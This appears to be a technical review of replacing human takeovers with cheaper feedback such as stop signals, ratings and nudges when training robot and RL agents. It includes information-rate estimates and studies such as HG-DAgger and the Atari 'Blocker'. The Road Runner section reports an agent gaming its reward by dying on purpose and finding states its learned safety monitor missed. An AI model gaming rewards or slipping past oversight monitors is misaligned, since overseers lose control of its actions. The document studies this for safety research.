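# Lower-effort human feedback as a substitute for full takeovers in training safe agents

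## How takeover-based training works and what a takeover teaches

In takeover-based training, a human supervisor watches a robot or other agent work, seizes control when it errs, and hands control back once the trouble is over. The stretch under the supervisor's control is called a takeover, and the agent learns from what the supervisor did. The training changes the agent's policy, the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The method belongs to interactive imitation learning, which *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari et al., 2022) defines as learning from a teacher who stays in the loop while a system makes a sequence of decisions. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (Welte and Rayyes, 2025) describes the usual process as pre-training a policy on human demonstrations, running it in the real world, and having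 a person correct its errors as they occur.

Takeovers prevent damage during training and supply data for the next version of the policy, but they take up a skilled person's time. Pressing a stop button or commenting on a recording takes less effort. Whether such feedback can replace some takeovers depends on what the policy learns from a takeover. Most of the evidence comes from robot arms, mobile robots and simulators, so applying it to other agents is an inference.

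The example used throughout is a robot arm that picks up a peg and inserts it into a tight hole while a supervisor sits beside it. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, trained an arm on this task, and a run (also called a rollout or episode) took about 24 seconds. In the example failure, the peg arrives slightly tilted, its tip catches the rim of the hole, and the arm keeps pushing.

### Why copying demonstrations fails

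The simplest way to train the arm is behavioural cloning, which records a person inserting the peg many times and then fits a policy that reproduces the person's action in each recorded situation. A competent demonstrator rarely jams the peg, so the recordings show almost nothing about how to free it. A small error carries the arm into a situation that no demonstration covered, where its next action is likely to be worse.

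*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how bad this can get. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations the demonstrator visited, and an episode lasts T steps. The policy can make its first error at any step, and may then keep erring until the episode ends. If the penalty for each step is at most 1, the extra penalty over the episode can reach T²ε. If the arm takes ten actions a second, T is 240, and an error rate of one in a thousand allows an extra penalty of up to 57.6.

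Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts from a policy trained on demonstrations and repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the situations it reaches.
2. Have the expert label each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
3. Add the labels to all earlier data and retrain.

The training data then come to cover the policy's own mistakes. With enough rounds, the extra cost falls to about uTε plus a constant, where ε now measures the error of the best available policy on the combined data. The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the episode if the expert acts from then on. It is small when a peg tilts and a person can straighten it at once, but when a peg snaps it can be as large as the episode length, and the guarantee is then no better than for plain copying. The theory therefore favours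 DAgger where mistakes are reversible, which matters for safety.

In a kart-racing game on a track with open edges, Ross and colleagues found that training a cloned policy on more laps by a human expert did not make it fall off less often, because most of the laps were alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off.

DAgger suits human experts badly, however. In its plain form a person must name the right steering angle for a car they are not steering, and so cannot feel the effect of their own choices. Some versions switch control between person and policy at random, which feels to the driver like a lag in the controls. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, a human-gated variant, let the person decide instead. The policy drives until the supervisor judges the state unsafe. The supervisor then has sole control until they choose to give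 it back:

executed action = g(x) · (human's action) + (1 − g(x)) · (policy's action)

Here g(x) is 1 when the supervisor considers state x outside the permitted set and 0 otherwise. Only actions taken while g is 1 enter the training data. In a short test on a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that the sample is too small for firm conclusions, and that their method does not suit settings where a person cannot spot and react to danger quickly.

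Recent results are firmer. On the peg task, the starting policy of Ai and colleagues succeeded in 7 of 25 attempts. Adding 100 demonstrations raised that to 12, while instead adding 100 corrective episodes, collected with HG-DAgger over four rounds, raised it to 23. Across eight tasks, success rates rose by an average of 68.3 percentage points with corrections and 32.7 with demonstrations, and the time under takeover per episode fell by 72% over the four rounds.

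### One takeover, step by step

In an example run of 24 seconds, the arm spends the first 13 seconds grasping the peg and approaching the hole while the supervisor does nothing. At second 13 the peg begins to tilt, and at second 15 it touches the rim and stops moving forward. At second 17 the supervisor takes hold of the controls, lifts the peg, straightens it and lowers it into the hole. They let go at second 21, and the policy finishes the job. In Ai and colleagues' system, the controls are a motorised arm that mirrors the robot's movements, so touching it starts the takeover from the robot's current pose and releasing it ends the takeover.

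This one event carries five separable pieces of information.

The moment of takeover marks a state that the supervisor judged bad. It comes late, since the failure began at second 13. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) allow for this delay on a small self-driving car by also marking the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. The timing of takeovers also generalises to new states. Kelly and colleagues logged how uncertain the policy was whenever a driver took over, and used the later readings to set a danger threshold. In simulation, episodes that began above the threshold had about 12 times the collision rate of those that began below it.

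The supervisor's actions show what they preferred to do in that state, in this case lifting rather than pushing. The sequence of actions also shows how to recover from a jam and resume normal operation, which ordinary demonstrations seldom include.

Handing back control implies that the supervisor expects the policy to cope from there. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) points out that this judgment requires guessing how the robot will behave next.

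The remaining piece is silence. For most of the run the supervisor chose not to act, which suggests that the arm's behaviour was good enough. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, give this a formula:

P(takeover) = Φ( Q(s, human's action) − expected Q(s, robot's action) − c )

Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. The expectation is taken over what the person thinks the robot will do. A person is quick to intervene when a robot arm speeds towards a glass jar on the edge of a counter, and slower when the jar is plastic, because less is at stake. So a lack of intervention is weaker evidence of good behaviour when stepping in takes a lot of effort, or when the person misjudges what the robot is about to do.

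HG-DAgger does not train on the periods when the supervisor lets the robot act unassisted. Spencer and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way can imitate recoveries perfectly and still do arbitrarily badly at avoiding the need for them. On their car, HG-DAgger reached collision-free cornering with somewhat fewer human inputs than their own method (223 against 311), but its final steering was about 60% jerkier because its data consisted largely of abrupt rescues. Korkmaz and Bıyık's method, which models the supervisor's choices, reached 80% success on a real block-insertion task after four rounds of three episodes, while methods without such a model made little progress. In simulation, however, Ai and colleagues found that HG-DAgger beat two methods that also trained on the robot's unassisted behaviour, although a script rather than a person generated the corrective movements.

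### What takeovers cost

Watching is the largest cost in the example: the supervisor steers for four seconds and watches for twenty. (Active time and monitoring time need separate accounts, which the next section gives.)

Switching attention adds to a supervisor's burden when they have other work. Hoque and colleagues define this burden as L × C + D, where L is the delay per switch, C the number of switches and D the time in control. Each takeover involves a switch in and a switch out, so ten takeovers of two actions each give a burden of 20L + 20, while two takeovers of ten actions each give 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40, although the supervisor steers for 20 actions in both cases. The formula doesn't count time spent watching, because in their system the robot requests help. Human-gated methods assume that someone is watching all the time.

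Remote control also requires skill and equipment. The control arms and accessories that Ai and colleagues built for a two-armed mobile robot cost $1,257 in parts. Humanoids need more. In *ROVE* (2026), a training system from XPENG Robotics, one person watches for failures, and an operator wearing a motion-capture rig and headset matches their body to the robot's pose before taking over.

Finally, someone has to reset the scene by freeing the peg and putting it back on the table. Lower-effort feedback does little to reduce this work, since any method that runs a real robot repeatedly requires it.

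### An imperfect baseline

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that a takeover gives the correct answer and lower-effort feedback approximates it. Eight people familiar with remote control each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks (lifting a block, moving a can and fitting a square nut on a peg). The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps. To score them, the researchers separately trained a strong reference policy for each task, along with a model that estimated how close any state was to success.

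People stepped in when progress stalled. The quality of the robot's latest action was nearly the same whether or not a takeover followed, but in the steps before a takeover, the estimated closeness to success had typically levelled off or dropped. This counts against models that consider only the current state, as Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge theirs does. Stalled progress is still a rough predictor. On held-out data, a model built on it flagged 61% of the steps under human control, but only 17.5% of the steps it flagged were under human control.

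The corrections were noisy. The human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant, compared with 50% by chance. The route to the goal after a typical takeover action was 3.16 times as long as the best route, compared with 1.91 times for actions in ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than it was when the person took over.

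These scores probably understate the quality of the corrections. They measure speed to the goal, so they penalize deliberately gentle movements and sound strategies that differ from the reference policy's, such as grasping from the left when the reference grasps from the right. The participants also worked from two camera views with a simplified controller. But the problem also occurs on real hardware. *ROVE* describes an adaptation phase at the start of each takeover in which even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hand back. On two humanoid tasks, wiping a whiteboard and loading a toaster, HG-DAgger trained on such takeovers did worse than the policy it started from.

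HG-DAgger's success on the peg task is compatible with this if the quality of the corrections decides the outcome. In simulations by Teegavarapu and colleagues, HG-DAgger was competitive when the supervisor was flawless but fell behind methods that treat corrections as hints when the supervisor was weaker. An interface that starts the person in the robot's exact pose should therefore help by improving the corrections. How often people step in also matters. In simulations by Spencer and colleagues, a supervisor who took over too readily wasted effort and kept the car from encountering informative situations, while one who was too tolerant taught it almost nothing.

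A substitute therefore has to match a noisy signal, which is a lower bar than matching expert control. It may also need to supply only the part of the takeover that the policy lacks. Five forms of feedback are candidates:

- A stop signal is a one-button input that halts the arm or blocks its next action without showing what to do instead.
- An evaluative rating is a judgement of how good the behaviour was, such as a thumbs-down as the peg hits the rim or a score for the whole attempt.
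- A nudge is a brief input that shifts the arm's action in some direction, say a little to the left, while the policy keeps control.
- A language correction is a spoken or written phrase that says how the behaviour should change, such as "straighten the peg before you push".
- Retrospective review is feedback on a recorded episode after it has ended, for instance marking second 13 as the point where the peg began to tilt.

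## Measuring information per second of human attention

Comparing a button press with four seconds of steering requires a common unit, such as the bit. One bit is the amount of information in a yes/no answer when both answers were equally likely. Counting bits requires a model of how feedback depends on what the supervisor wants, and calculating bits per second also requires deciding which seconds of the supervisor's time to count.

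### Feedback as a noisy choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) provides such a model. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for some behaviour of the robot. The person tends to choose the option whose behaviour has the highest reward, meaning the score they would give it. The learning algorithm isn't given these scores, so it infers them from the choice.

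The options are often implicit. A supervisor who presses stop as the peg jams could instead have done nothing, so the press is evidence that they prefer a stopped arm to one that keeps pushing. The table applies the scheme to several kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signal | Stop, or do nothing | The arm stays where it is for the rest of the episode, or carries on as planned |
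| Thumbs rating | Up or down | Up: what the robot did. Down: what the person had expected instead |
| Nudge | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Language correction | Every phrase the person might have used | Any path that fits the phrase |
| Marking the best part of a recording | Every segment of a given length | The segment itself |
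| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |

A takeover resembles a demonstration that begins partway through an episode. The probability that the person chooses option c is

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for and the sum runs over all the options c′. The rationality parameter β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best option. A negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worst.

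Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from the idea that people settle for what is good enough. Suppose we know only the average amount by which a person's choices fall short of the best option. Of all the probability distributions with that average shortfall, the formula gives the one with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

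For example, suppose the supervisor of the peg task is equally likely to be one of two kinds of person. The first cares about damage to the rim and gives continued pushing a reward of −2. The second cares mostly about finishing and gives it +1. Both give stopping a reward of 0. With β = 1, the first person presses stop with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, and the second with probability 27%. If the supervisor presses stop, Bayes' rule raises the probability that they care about the rim from 50% to 77%.

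The model can fail in two ways. First, the algorithm may assume the wrong options. A supervisor who was looking away could not have chosen to stop the arm, so their silence is not evidence about it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk for all implicit option sets. Second, the formula's model of noise, a Boltzmann distribution, may have the wrong form. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) object that people do more than make random errors. Their feedback varies with personality, expertise, setting, and how tired or motivated they are as a session goes on. A single fixed β captures none of this, so any figure in bits holds only under the model that produced it.

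### Expected information gain

Entropy measures uncertainty. If the possible answers to a question have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Two equally likely answers have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain answer has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain from a piece of feedback is the uncertainty about the supervisor's wishes beforehand, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards:

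gain = H(wishes) − average over possible feedback of H(wishes given that feedback)

*Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Cui, Koppol et al., 2021) uses this quantity to compare types of interaction. In the example with two kinds of supervisor, the starting uncertainty is 1 bit. Observing whether the supervisor stops the arm reduces it to an average of 0.70 bits, a gain of 0.30 bits. With a more reliable supervisor (β = 3), the same button yields 0.85 bits.

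A person's answer can convey at most the logarithm of the number of options. A choice between two recordings, for instance, conveys at most 1 bit, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. Many questions yield far less than their maximum. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a car that asks whether its passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The question splits the range of possible speeds in half, but a person can't tell the two speeds apart, so the answer conveys almost no information.

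The gain also depends on what the algorithm has already learned and how reliable the person is, so no form of feedback has a fixed value in bits. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found that it was best to request demonstrations at first and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), demonstrations convey the most when the person is reliable (high β). Comparisons convey more when the person is noisier, because a well-chosen pair leaves out uninformative options that the person might otherwise pick.

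### Dividing by time

Jeon and colleagues remark that costs such as human time are easy to add to their calculation, and some algorithms, including the one in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), weigh gain against cost when choosing which kind of feedback to request. For a supervisor watching a robot, there are two reasonable rates:

- active rate = information gain / active time
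- attention rate = information gain / (active time + monitoring time)

Active time is the seconds spent giving input, and monitoring time is the seconds spent watching in case input is needed. The active rate is appropriate when the supervisor would be watching anyway, for instance because a safety rule requires it, and the attention rate is appropriate when the supervisor could otherwise do something else.

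In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that accounting for time can considerably change how kinds of feedback compare. Their algorithm learned to classify words as positive or negative from three kinds of answer. An annotator could label one word, pick out and label the most positive or most negative of four words, or rank all four and mark where the positive ones ended. The researchers simulated the answers from human ratings and timed real people giving each kind.

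| Answer | Seconds per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Select from four words | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

The totals are the product of the two preceding columns. Ranking cut the number of answers by 85% but the time by only 42%, and ended up slightly slower than selection. Ranking ten words at once did better, so the result doesn't count against rankings in general. Sorting words is also very different from supervising a robot, and the annotators had nothing to monitor. Still, the study shows that the number of interactions can be a poor measure of how much time they take.

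### An illustrative count

Consider an invented episode that lasts 30 seconds and contains 600 steps, or 20 per second. The supervisor gives one piece of feedback.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the whole episode has two options and a ceiling of 1 bit.

A stop signal can come at any of the 600 steps or not at all, which makes 601 options and a ceiling of log₂(601), or about 9.2 bits. Jeon and colleagues count only two options, stop or carry on, because they take the timing as given, whereas here the timing also carries information. But no supervisor can time a press to a twentieth of a second. If the press is accurate only to the nearest second, there are 31 options and the ceiling is about 5 bits.

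A nudge can push the arm in either direction, or not at all, along each of three axes. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, so the nudge's direction carries at most log₂(27), or about 4.8 bits. The timing of the nudge would add to the total.

A takeover can convey far more information. If the supervisor steers for 4 seconds with the same 27 options at each step, they make 80 choices, worth up to 380 bits. Finer controls raise this limit. *The Value of Interaction in Data Intelligence* (2018) calculates that an ordinary computer mouse, sampled 100 times a second, can deliver about 2,298 bits per second.

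Little of that capacity is used, because successive actions are largely redundant. A supervisor who is lifting the peg at one step will almost certainly still be lifting it a twentieth of a second later. If the supervisor repeats their previous direction 95% of the time and otherwise switches to one of the other 26 at random, each step after the first adds only about 0.52 bits, and the whole takeover carries about 46 bits instead of 380.

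Measurements of people suggest similar or lower figures. Zheng and Meister surveyed information rates across a wide range of human behaviour, and *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) reports their typical figure as about 10 bits per second. At that rate, a 4-second takeover conveys about 40 bits.

Treating the takeover as a series of reaching movements gives a lower estimate. Fitts's law, a standard model of aimed movement, gives the difficulty of a reach in bits as log₂(A/W + 1), where A is the distance to the target and W is the target's width. In *Using Fitts' Law to Benchmark Assisted Human-Robot Performance* (Pan, Eden and colleagues, 2024), 24 people steered a real robot arm to targets one or two centimetres wide, and the difficulty of each reach was between 2.8 and 4.6 bits. If lifting, straightening and lowering the peg count as three such reaches, the takeover contains 8 to 14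 bits.

The next table divides these figures by each denominator, assuming that a button press, rating or nudge takes one second of active time and that the supervisor attends to the full 30 seconds, including the time spent on input.

| Feedback | Bits | Active seconds | Bits per active second | Bits per second of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs rating | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Stop, exact to the step | 9.2 | 1 | 9.2 | 0.31 |
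| Stop, accurate to a second | 5.0 | 1 | 5.0 | 0.17 |
| Nudge | 4.8 | 1 | 4.8 | 0.16 |
| Takeover, at 10 bits per second | 40 | 4 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Takeover, as three reaches | 8–14 | 4 | 2.1–3.5 | 0.28–0.46 |

By the lower estimate, the takeover conveys less information per active second than a stop that is accurate to a second, but more per second of attention. When every form of feedback requires the same 30 seconds of watching, a short input saves almost no attention, so the form that conveys the most per episode also has the highest rate per second of attention. Lower-effort feedback improves its rate only if it also reduces watching time. A stop at second 15 that ends the episode halves the watching time and doubles the rate for that episode. A supervisor who can rate several robots at once, or skim recordings, also saves watching time.

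These figures are upper bounds and rough estimates, and they overstate the information in every form of feedback. The figure for a stop assumes that a failure is equally likely in any second. The figures for a takeover include every detail of the movement, even those unrelated to what the supervisor wants. For example, much of the precision in lowering a peg reflects the location of the hole, which the robot's cameras may already have detected.

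### Errors, rare events and safety

Mistakes reduce the information in a rating faster than one might expect. If a supervisor presses the wrong thumb 10% of the time, each answer leaves an uncertainty of

−0.1 log₂(0.1) − 0.9 log₂(0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

about which answer was right. A binary label therefore conveys at most about 0.53 bits. A 10% error rate has cut the information almost in half, because the algorithm doesn't know which labels are the wrong ones.

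Rarity has an even larger effect. Take a yes/no danger signal that never errs and fires in 1% of episodes. Its average information is

−0.01 log₂(0.01) − 0.99 log₂(0.99) ≈ 0.08 bits

per episode. The average conceals a wide gap. When the signal fires it conveys 6.6 bits, since the event was so unlikely, and when it stays silent it conveys about 0.01. If the supervisor also errs 10% of the time in either direction, the average falls to about 0.025 bits, and only one alarm in twelve is real.

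A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating of whether the arm moved elegantly would carry 1 bit if both answers were equally likely. That is more than twelve times the average of the perfect danger signal, but the rating would not do more for safety. Bits measure how much an answer reduces uncertainty, whether it concerns taste or a broken wrist. An algorithm that always requests the feedback with the highest expected information gain would therefore tend to neglect rare dangers, unless its designers also weighted each answer by the harm it could prevent. *Leverage Laws* (2026), which defines a similar rate for exchanges between people and AI agents, counts only "useful" bits and acknowledges that much depends on how that word is defined.

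Subtle dangers create another problem. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) points out that people may split evenly between two options because the difference is large but hard to see. The standard model assumes that an even split means the options are about equally good. Suppose two recordings show the peg going in, but in one the arm pressed almost hard enough to snap it, without any visible sign. Viewers might split 50–50. Such maximally unpredictable answers are usually taken as a sign of an informative question, but here they would reveal nothing about which run was safer.

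In Xing's model, an attention factor multiplies the difference in reward between the two options, much as β does in Jeon and colleagues' formula. When attention is low, the information in each answer is proportional to the square of this factor, so halving the attention leaves a quarter of the information, and it takes about four times as many answers to tell which option is better. With no attention, no number of answers is enough. Answers alone also can't show whether the difference in reward is small or the person overlooked a larger one.

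The evidence for this is mostly mathematical. In about 15,000 human votes between pairs of chatbots, Xing found more circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) than chance would explain. Uneven attention could produce this pattern, but so could pooling different voters and prompts. The implication for robot supervision is that a quick glance may yield less information per second than a longer look.

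### How demanding each form is

A second spent choosing between two thumbs may also be easier than a second spent on something more intricate. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, measured such differences with 144 people recruited online. Half worked on a lunar lander game, in which a spacecraft has to land upright between two flags, and half on captions for photographs. Everyone used four types of interaction, in varying order, and answered five questions with each:

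- Demonstration: fly the lander with four keys, or type a caption.
- Thumbs rating: judge a video of a landing, or a suggested caption, as good or bad.
- Comparison: choose the better of two videos or two captions.
- Marking the good part: use a slider to select the best portion of a landing, or a grid to select the parts of the photograph that best justify the caption.

While they worked, participants had to press a key whenever a coloured circle turned pink. Slower reactions suggest that the main task takes up more of a person's mental capacity. Afterwards, participants rated the mental effort of each type on a nine-point scale.

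Marking the good part was the most demanding type of feedback by most measures. In both tasks, people rated it as more effortful than each of the other three types, spent the most time on it, and found it the most frustrating and the hardest to use. Thumbs ratings and demonstrations were the least demanding overall. In the lander game, comparisons took longer than either, probably in part because people had to watch two videos. The researchers had expected effort to rise with the number of possible responses, but demonstrations have by far the most and were among the least demanding. The researchers suggest that people take mental shortcuts and never consider most of the possibilities.

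The reaction task gave different results. In the lander game, people reacted more slowly to the circle while giving demonstrations than while giving thumbs ratings, and their reactions while marking were not notably fast or slow. In the caption task, they reacted fastest while marking. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people who spent longer on a question had more opportunity to attend to the circle. Reaction times may matter more than effort ratings when supervising a real robot, since someone absorbed in steering could miss a hand reaching into the workspace.

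Of these findings, the ease of giving demonstrations is the most relevant to replacing takeovers, but it is also the least likely to carry over to a robot arm. The lander has four keys, while an arm usually has six or seven joints and a gripper. Bıyık and colleagues note that people often find such arms too difficult to operate by hand. Even Pan and colleagues' reaching task was simplified, because the controller held the depth fixed and participants moved the arm only within a vertical plane.

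The types of feedback also differ in physical effort. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compares people who answered preference questions with a separate group who corrected a robot arm by moving it with their hands. The average rating of physical demand was 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for the corrections. Each group had only 12 people, but the gap is large. Corrections made with a remote controller would probably fall in between.

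A takeover is also harder than a demonstration in ways that neither study measured. Participants in the lander game began each flight from the start, when they were ready, with no period of watching beforehand. A supervisor has to watch the robot, notice the problem, decide to act, and continue the movement from wherever the robot left it.

The results for thumbs ratings and marking should transfer better, because both involve watching a video and answering a question about it, whatever the video shows. But finding the moment when a failure began is a different task from marking the best part of a landing, and it may be easier, because a jammed peg gives the viewer something definite to look for.

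## Binary stop signals

Suppose the supervisor of the peg task has only a stop button. When the peg catches on the rim, they press it, and the arm freezes until someone resets the scene. Like a takeover, the press records when the supervisor intervened, but it doesn't record the movements that would have freed the peg.

Researchers have used stop signals for training in four ways: training a classifier to imitate the person's decisions, training a model to predict stops so that the robot can plan around them, ending the episode early when the person signals a stop, and treating the stop as a penalty. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. The original methods date from 2017 to 2023. Their successors from 2025 and 2026 mostly try to handle the poor timing and uneven quality of human interventions.

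### Imitating the person's blocking decisions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted an agent to learn a task without a single catastrophic action, meaning one that the supervisor would find unacceptable even at the start of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't achieve this, because the agent learns that an action is bad by trying it. Their scheme puts a person between the agent and its environment:

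1. The agent proposes an action, and the person allows or blocks it. If they block it, a safe action replaces it and the agent receives a penalty.
2. A neural network, the Blocker, learns from these decisions to predict which actions the person would block.
3. The Blocker replaces the person and checks every action from then on.

The Blocker is a simple cost function that learns how unsafe an action is, separately from the task reward. The researchers set its threshold to block too many actions rather than too few, because a missed catastrophe is worse than a needless block. They relaxed it only as far as the agent needed to learn the task. The person didn't have to demonstrate good play. In Pong, for example, a blocked action was always replaced with "up".

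Saunders and colleagues tested the scheme on three Atari games. They chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe, since the games have no real ones. Two of the researchers watched slowed-down games for about four hours and blocked the agent when necessary. The Blocker then took over this job for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

| Game | Declared catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
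|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

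Road Runner was harder because dying could raise the agent's score. If the agent died at the right moment, it repeated part of Level 1, where it scored more than on Level 2. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this exploit, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker didn't classify this unfamiliar scene as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels. Retraining the Blocker on the corrected labels cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

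This failure matters beyond Atari because an agent exploring for reward will also encounter situations the classifier misjudges, and it will return to those that yield reward. A Blocker's accuracy on held-out recordings can therefore overstate how well it will restrain an agent that is still learning.

Saunders and colleagues also tried a simpler design that penalised catastrophes without blocking them. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate never seemed to reach zero, even though the penalty in Pong and Road Runner exceeded anything the agent could earn in an episode. In Pong, they traced the problem to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network forgets what it learned earlier as it learns new things. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a forbidden action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten.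 The agent stopped attempting forbidden actions only when the researchers froze the network and made it always choose its top-rated action. An agent that keeps learning therefore needs continued oversight.

All three catastrophes were also "locally avoidable", meaning that a different action at the last moment would prevent them. Many failures can't be prevented that late. When an agent loses a point in Pong, for example, it may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier, so blocking the final action achieves nothing.

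### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time that their method needs with a short formula:

C = t × N = t × ρ × N_cat

The total time is C = t × N, where t is the seconds per label and N is the number of labels. N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs (N_cat) multiplied by the number of observations the person must view for each one (ρ). In Pong, a label took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples, so C was 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

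The figure is low because the agent had not yet learned to avoid the forbidden zone. Once it had, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that already behaved this well would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of uninterrupted watching. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with ledges. If falling off a ledge counted as a catastrophe, a person would have to watch all those frames, which would take at least a year. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the labour would be infeasible in more complex environments.

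As the agent improves, the supervisor also conveys less information per second of watching, by the measure from the previous section. If we treat the labels as independent and one in 166 is "catastrophic", each label conveys 0.053 bits on average, or 0.066 bits per second at 0.8 seconds per label. If only one in 100,000 is "catastrophic", the rate is about 0.0002 bits per second, roughly 300 times lower.

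Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) later reported much faster labelling in *Look Before You Leap*, at about 0.1 seconds per label. They trained simulated agents to move a puck or a two-jointed arm to a target without touching an obstacle, and to walk a four-legged "ant" past barriers. The next table compares their figures with those for Pong. The label counts for their tasks come from dividing the total time by 0.1 seconds.

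| Setting | Seconds per label | Labels | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, new agent | 0.8 | 19,920 | 4.4 |
| Pong, agent that already avoids the zone (hypothetical) | 0.8 | 12 million | 2,667 |
| Puck and arm | 0.1 | about 108,000 | 3 |
| Ant | 0.1 | about 180,000 | 5 |

Each label took an eighth of the time, but the person gave five to nine times as many, so total oversight time did not fall eightfold. Saunders and colleagues put the human limit at about 0.1 seconds, which leaves little room for faster labelling. The speed also depended on an easy question, since the person labelled only contact with the obstacle and didn't have to judge whether a collision was coming.

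Xu and colleagues kept the number of labels down in two ways. They hid the penalty for collisions during the labelling phase, so that the agent would not learn to avoid the obstacle, and they sometimes started the agent right beside the obstacle. Both methods lower ρ by producing more failures, which is harmless in a simulator but would break more pegs on a real arm.

Their more important advance was to look ahead. The agent learns a model of how its environment responds to actions, uses it to imagine the next several steps, and has the Blocker check the imagined states for danger. If the Blocker finds any, a planner chooses a safer action. In one version of the puck task, the puck can stop within a single step. In the other, it may need a dozen steps to brake from full speed, so a block at the last moment comes too late. A version of Saunders and colleagues' method that used the same Blocker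 handled the first puck but not the second, while the look-ahead method had almost no catastrophes on either. On the harder tasks, it reduced collisions but did not eliminate them. The designer also has to know roughly how far ahead the agent needs to look.

### Predicting stops and planning around them

A Blocker vetoes the actions of a separate policy, whereas *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) drove a small wheeled robot along pavements without one, using only predictions of when a person would intervene. Developers of autonomous vehicles call these interventions disengagements and already record them during testing.

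A person followed the robot with a remote control and switched off its autonomy when it had hit an obstacle or entered a street or driveway, or was about to do so. They then steered it back onto the pavement and switched autonomy on again. The method learns only from the camera images, the robot's commands, and whether autonomy was on or off. It doesn't imitate the person's steering, although that steering resembles a takeover.

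From these records, a neural network learns to take the current image and a sequence of future steering commands and predict the probability of disengagement at each future step. Disengagements are rare, so half the examples in each training batch end in one. When the robot drives, it repeats a short cycle:

1. Generate many candidate sequences of steering commands.
2. Score each one by adding up its predicted disengagement probabilities, plus a penalty for steering away from the goal.
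3. Carry out the first command of the best sequence, then plan again from the new image.

The experiments had no junctions, so Kahn and colleagues set the goal penalty to zero. The robot therefore learned to follow a pavement without any description of the task beyond the stops. It chose only its heading, so it couldn't avoid disengagement by standing still.

The training data covered 17.4 kilometres and six hours, with 1,926 disengagements, or about one every 11 seconds. On 2.3 kilometres of new pavement, the robot travelled 87.5 metres on average between disengagements. A policy cloned from the same data averaged 13.4 metres, and a reinforcement learning method that received a reward of −1 for each disengagement averaged 2.0. The gap between the two methods that learned from disengagements suggests that performance depends at least as much on how an algorithm uses stops as on having them.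 But Kahn and colleagues had to reimplement the reinforcement learning method from other people's code, and they trained it on a fixed set of recordings, without further practice.

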